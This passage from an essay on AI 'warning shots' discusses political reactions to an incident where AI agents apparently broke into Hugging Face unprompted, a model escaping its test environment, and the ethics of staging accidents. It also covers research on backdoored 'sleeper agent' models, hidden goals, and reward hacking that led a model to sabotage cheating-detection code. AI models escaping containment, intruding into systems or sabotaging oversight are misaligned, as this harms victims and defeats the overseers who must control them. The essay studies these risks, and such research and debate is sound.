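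They also expect people to get used to warnings. An AI that tries to escape in a contrived test gets little attention, and a slightly more competent attempt a year later no longer seems new. A disaster could even strengthen the case for developing AI faster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

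Governments can also respond forcefully to the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an opportunity. The example makes preparation look even more important, since people with bad plans can use a policy window as easily as people with good ones.

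Other writers agree about preparation but are less pessimistic. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how the release of ChatGPT transformed the author's expectations about AI, but only because the author had spent years working out what such a system would mean. Somebody without that background could have seen only an entertaining chatbot. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody plans what to do after an ambiguous warning.

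The events of 2026 only partly fit the sceptics' account. The federal government did respond mainly with voluntary measures, and the president resisted anything stronger. But one commenter on Soares's essay was nearly right. They suggested that even if policy did not change, a warning might lead the main AI companies to slow down or concentrate more on safety, which could give researchers a couple of extra years. The pauses lasted only days or weeks, though the companies' leaders became much more willing to say in public that the industry was moving too fast.

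People also had not lost interest by December. Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta became public soon after the attack on Hugging Face, and members of Congress were still writing bills and forming caucuses four months later. But five months is too short to rule out the habituation that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, especially if the next incidents also do little damage.

### Why this incident registered when earlier ones did not

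The reaction in July is surprising because so little about the attack was new. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay from early August, lists several earlier incidents that might have provoked the same response.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent to do 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made the front pages, but Congress's only response was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. During a related attack on a water company, Claude identified the systems that control physical equipment as a valuable target, although the attackers had not been looking for them.

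The most similar case came in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. On 1 July, a security company described what it believed was the first ransomware operation that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Neither incident led to much political action.

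The essay suggests that the attack on Hugging Face made a better story because it sounded like science fiction come true. But it gives more weight to who reported each incident and how. OpenAI announced the attack prominently and said it mattered. Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page technical document, and small security companies published most of what people knew about the Mexican attacks. The essay concludes that people have to construct a warning shot deliberately, by getting a clear account of an incident to those who can act on it.

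This explanation is plausible, but the attack also differed from the earlier cases in other respects. The agents found previously unknown security flaws and broke into a company whose services AI researchers use every day. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have reported it only in an appendix. The earlier attacks also had a human criminal or spy to blame, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

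### Harm, capability or company influence

The amount of harm can't explain the response. The Mexican attacks did far more damage to ordinary people than the theft of some code and test data from Hugging Face, but had much less effect on American politics. This may be partly because the victims were in another country. People may therefore fail to learn from the harm a weak system does, even when it is serious, if it happens elsewhere or has a familiar kind of culprit.

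Capability explains more, particularly inside the companies. OpenAI paused some work on Astra after tests indicated that the model could reach a critical level of hacking ability, which would have been a reason to pause even if no agent had ever attacked anyone. In October, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the hacking incidents "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet" (The Indian Express, 2026). He was worried about what stronger systems would do over the next few years, which is close to the 2019 commenter's reasoning.

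Company influence is harder to measure. By September, leading AI companies were asking for more oversight, and a federal law could suit them if it replaced many state laws. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules for three years, and its sponsors wrote it before anyone knew about the attack. The White House accord also imposed no legal obligations on the companies. But the companies lost time and money by pausing, and two of the strongest demands for action came from state attorneys general and from members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence. Lobbying may have affected the form of the response more than whether there was one.

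All three influences were present at once, so we can't separate their effects from a single episode. The episode does give some support to the idea that people react more strongly when an AI system acts on its own than when somebody misuses it. The attackers in Mexico and the Chinese hackers used agents, but people chose the targets, as they would when misusing an oracle. Those cases faded quickly from American politics, while the break-in that nobody had ordered led to letters within three weeks and a series of bills. The Mythos escape in April is strong evidence against the idea, because it was also unprompted and hardly anyone outside the field reacted, though there was no outside victim to announce it.

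## Is it acceptable to permit or stage an early accident?

The 2019 commenter did not want anyone to arrange a mild accident, or let one happen, even if it could prevent a much worse one later. There were several reasons, including the huge risk to the AI safety community's reputation and the unilateralist's curse. The commenter was cautious even about discussing the subject, and invited anyone who thought the discussion shouldn't be public to say so privately or anonymously.

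If people learned that safety researchers had staged an accident, they would have good reason to doubt every later warning. People would probably also draw the wrong lesson from a staged accident. It would have an obvious human culprit, so the natural response would be to prosecute that person and carry on building agents.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where several people could each take an action that affects everybody. These people all want what is best overall, but each relies on their own judgement. The action will then happen too often, because only one person has to overestimate its value and take it.

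Suppose four groups are each deciding whether to release a weak agent without safeguards, in the hope that a small accident will alert the world. The true net value of the release is −1 on some scale, and the groups estimate it at −2.1, −1.4, −0.7 and +0.2. Their estimates average out to the true value, but the fourth group thinks the release would do more good than harm and goes ahead.

If *p* is the chance that any one group wrongly thinks the action is worthwhile, and *N* is the number of groups, then:

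chance that somebody acts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single group then has a 16% chance of judging an action worth −1 to be beneficial. With four groups, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This can happen even if no group is selfish or biased.

The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder therefore bids less. A group considering a risky action can similarly ask what it would believe if every other group had considered the action and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the action is as likely to be good as bad, and the groups' errors are about as large as the usual differences in value, each of four groups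 should act only if it estimates the action's value at above 1. In the example, this would cut the chance of a release from 50% to about 9%. An action with a true value of +1 would still go ahead about 94% of the time.

People can also leave the decision to somebody else. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because the decision would no longer belong to whoever was most optimistic. A more practical rule is to defer to existing laws and customs. Most countries already prohibit releasing software to break into other people's computers, so this rule counts heavily against staging an accident.

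One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Anyone who released a weak agent would make a similar prediction about a program that might be able to copy itself.

In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) replies that many advances came from individuals who defied established norms. Hornbein also points out that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that history does not clearly support its advice to conform. This is a good reason not to use the curse against every bold project. But it offers little support for staging an accident, where harm to other people is the purpose and may be impossible to undo.

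### A funder decides whether to pay for a safeguard

We can use invented numbers to illustrate the commenter's narrower claim that preventing a recoverable accident may also prevent a useful warning. Suppose a funder could pay for software that stops weak agents from breaking into other systems, which would cut the chance of a serious accident over the next few years from 25% to 5%. The chance that people take effective action is 40% after an accident and 30% without one, because research and tests also persuade people. As in the earlier example, the later risk of existential catastrophe is 10% if people act and 30% if they don't.

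The hidden cost of the safeguard is:

fall in the chance of an accident × extra chance of action after an accident × reduction in risk if people act

This comes to 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The safeguard would raise the later risk from 23.5% to 23.9% because it would make a warning a little less likely.

Small benefits would be enough to offset the lost warning. If each accident had a 2% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, preventing accidents would immediately reduce the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. If the work also helped bring alignment into mainstream machine learning, as the commenter hoped, and so lowered the 30% risk to 29.4%, that alone would make up for the lost warning.

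The hidden harm would be four times as large if people never took effective action without an accident. That assumption was easier to believe in 2019 than in late 2026. By then several AI companies had reported serious incidents, and people would probably learn less from another than they did from the first.

The funder can also choose a safeguard that preserves most of what people would learn from an accident. The commenter's worry applies most to measures that make failures harder to see, such as penalising an agent until it stops misbehaving in front of its monitors. A monitor that blocks a break-in and saves a record of the attempt would protect the victims and still produce evidence. If monitors had stopped the attack on Hugging Face in time and OpenAI had published the records, the public would have heard a less dramatic story but learned much of the same information. The funder could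 make publication a condition of the grant.

In principle, the unilateralist's curse applies to safeguards too. If several funders can each pay for a safeguard, the most enthusiastic might pay for one that does more harm than good. But the mistake would usually be less serious, because the world would lose only a possible warning, and other events might still provide it.

### People who never agreed to the risk

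Calculations like this are a weak reason for the funder to let thousands of people die to preserve a small chance of a useful warning, because the deaths would be much more certain than the benefit. With about eight billion people alive, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the risk of extinction is equivalent to 32 million expected deaths, far more than the accident would kill. But the 0.4 points came from guesses, and slightly different guesses would make the safeguard reduce the total risk.

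The victims of an early accident would not have agreed to it. In the rock-climbing argument, the climber who goes without chalk is also the person spared the longer fall, but the people harmed by an early AI accident might gain nothing from it. They also couldn't consider the dangers and refuse to take part, as volunteers in a drug trial can. People whose medical records are on a server, for example, have no say in whether an agent breaks into it.

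It also matters how somebody is involved. Suppose an agent that runs a hospital's appointments has a fault that will make it cancel urgent operations:

- **Causing:** a researcher switches off the safeguard so that the agent will fail.
- **Permitting:** a manager finds the fault, could easily stop the agent, and leaves it running to see what happens.
- **Failing to prevent:** a funder could have paid somebody to look for such faults, but spent the money on another project.

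Many moral philosophers think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it, and worse to intend harm than merely to foresee it. On this view, the funder may have done nothing wrong if the other project looked more valuable. But a funder who withheld the money because they wanted the accident would be using the patients to persuade other people, even though the harm to the patients is the same either way. The manager's conduct is harder to justify than either funder's, because the patients depend on the manager to keep the system safe.

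A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would say that these distinctions matter only for their effects, which include effects on trust. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease, even after penicillin became widely available. The officials did not give the men syphilis, yet the study became one of the most notorious scandals in medical research.

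A funder can therefore reasonably consider the 2019 argument when choosing among many possible projects, but it is a poor reason to ignore a known fault that is easy to fix.

### Deliberately flawed models

Biologists study human diseases in mice and flies, which they call model organisms. Some AI researchers use the same name for AI systems they deliberately train to have a particular fault. The researchers can watch how the fault develops and test ways to find or remove it, without waiting for it to hurt anybody.

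In the 2024 paper Sleeper Agents, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it could even teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, and so to hide the fault better. This gives outsiders reason to doubt that a model is safe just because it has had the usual training.

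*People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks*, a forum post, objects that this kind of research does not capture real deceptive reasoning. The Sleeper Agents models had learned a habit without working out for themselves that deceiving people would help them reach a goal. The experiment is therefore some evidence about how hard a deceptive model would be to repair, but little evidence about how likely one is to appear.

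In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's weights or training data. This suggests that outside inspectors may need much more than the ability to talk to a model.

In the other experiment, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this other misbehaviour. The experiment is better evidence about how bad aims arise, because the researchers did not reward sabotage. But they supplied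 the information about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it, so a sceptic could still call the result contrived.

The researchers also have to keep such models secure. A flawed model is useful because it does something dangerous, and a more capable one could do real damage if it escaped or somebody stole it.

### Publishing what agents can do

Researchers can also test ordinary models and publish the results. Christiano recommended this in 2023, and wanted evaluators to release their tasks, the scores of particular agents, and descriptions of what those agents did well and badly. He thought this would mainly help outsiders, because people who work with language models already have a good sense of their abilities. But developers could benefit too, since they might otherwise trust a test because they wrongly believe the system can't distinguish it from real use. Christiano thought realistic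 improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, though he admitted the effect was hard to measure.

He also took the unilateralist's curse seriously. He wrote that small groups should not act against the consensus about a risk, but he believed most AI safety researchers supported publication. He would become more sceptical if a majority in some relevant community turned out to oppose it. His proposal is much easier to defend than a secret plan to stage an accident, because other people can object before the harm is done.

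A participant in the discussion feared that companies would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. They suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without saying which model achieved it. A member of the evaluation team, which later became METR, replied that the team had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. METR now publishes a time horizon for each model. This weakens the protection against such competition, but it lets outsiders see how quickly agents are improving.

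A critic of the evaluations raised the more basic objection that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once a test showed that a model was dangerous. The critic expected people either to train models until the models passed, or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down a lot. The critic would have preferred people to start setting hard limits on capability immediately.

Testing can also cause the accident it is supposed to replace, as it did in the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody staged that break-in, but evaluators who give a capable agent a dangerous task have to plan for the possibility that it escapes.

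### Whether somebody would have built it anyway

Another participant in the same discussion suggested asking whether somebody would have built the system anyway. The example was ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent that a user had instructed to destroy humanity. The participant argued that if people were about to build something like it, it could only help for evaluators to carefully try a controlled version before the underlying model was released. But building a better version than users would have made, or building it much sooner, was probably a bad idea.

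This test helps separate studying a danger from creating one. A laboratory that puts an existing model in a common scaffold and watches it try to steal a fake password adds little to the danger, since thousands of others could do the same, but one that invents a much better scaffold for the demonstration may have made something new that others can copy.

The test is harder to apply to OpenAI's hacking evaluations. Users were going to run GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent, so OpenAI had a strong reason to find out what it could do. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of the unreleased research model. OpenAI would probably have trained that model anyway, but without the evaluations, no customer would have set thousands of copies to work on hacking problems.

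The participant admitted that we can't know in advance what other people will build. Companies could also use the test to excuse one another, each building a dangerous system because it expects its rivals to. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse. If ten companies each estimate how soon a rival would build some system, the company with the earliest estimate will feel most justified in building it first, and that estimate may well be wrong.

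### Studying agency in weak models first

*The Agency Overhang*, a forum essay from soon after GPT-4's release, proposes a way to learn from weak agents without rushing to build strong ones. It accepts much of the planning-overhang argument and warns that a fairly harmless system could become extremely dangerous within weeks or months once somebody made it good at carrying out long plans.

The 2024 planning-overhang post used this danger as a reason to speed up agent research. *The Agency Overhang* reaches the opposite conclusion, that rushing "would just make us less safe". The overhang already existed, so every attempt to turn GPT-4 into an agent was risky. The essay recommends halting the training of more powerful language models to stop the overhang from growing. Researchers would then experiment with agents made from GPT-3 to learn how their goals form and change under different kinds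 of training. They would move on slowly to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only if they understood the GPT-3 agents and could show that they knew how to train them safely.

This proposal keeps the most attractive part of the 2019 argument, that people should meet goal-directed systems while they are weak, without requiring an accident or a faster race. But researchers may understand how goals form in a weak agent and still not understand a much more intelligent one, as the essay acknowledges. The plan also needs a halt that AI companies have never agreed to. By 2026 they had gone far beyond GPT-4, and customers were using much stronger agents every day. Researchers can still run the experiments on small models, but the results will come after the agents they were meant to prepare us for.

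The essay also disagrees with Christiano about publication. It recommends keeping results about agents' abilities secret, because other developers could use them to build better agents. Secrecy would reduce that danger, but the public and legislators would have to trust the researchers' conclusions without seeing the evidence, which is a lot to ask if those conclusions call for a halt to a profitable industry.

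### Whether demonstrations change policy

Demonstrations seem to have influenced companies more than legislators. Test results led OpenAI to pause some work on one model and shelve another, while Claude Mythos Preview's escape from a test environment had much less political effect than the attack on Hugging Face.

California's law on frontier AI came before the attack, so that does not show that governments need an accident before they will act. Comparing a break-in that made headlines around the world with a result deep in a technical document is also unfair. A fairer comparison would be with a demonstration that evaluators gave to legislators, using a model the legislators' staff had access to.

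A test result is most likely to matter when somebody has promised in advance to act on it. OpenAI had defined a critical level of hacking ability before Astra came close to it, so the company had a rule to apply when the results arrived. A legislature could similarly require companies to stop training a model if an independent test shows that it can break out of a secure network. The test would then have consequences even if it frightened nobody, and no member of the public would have to get hurt first.
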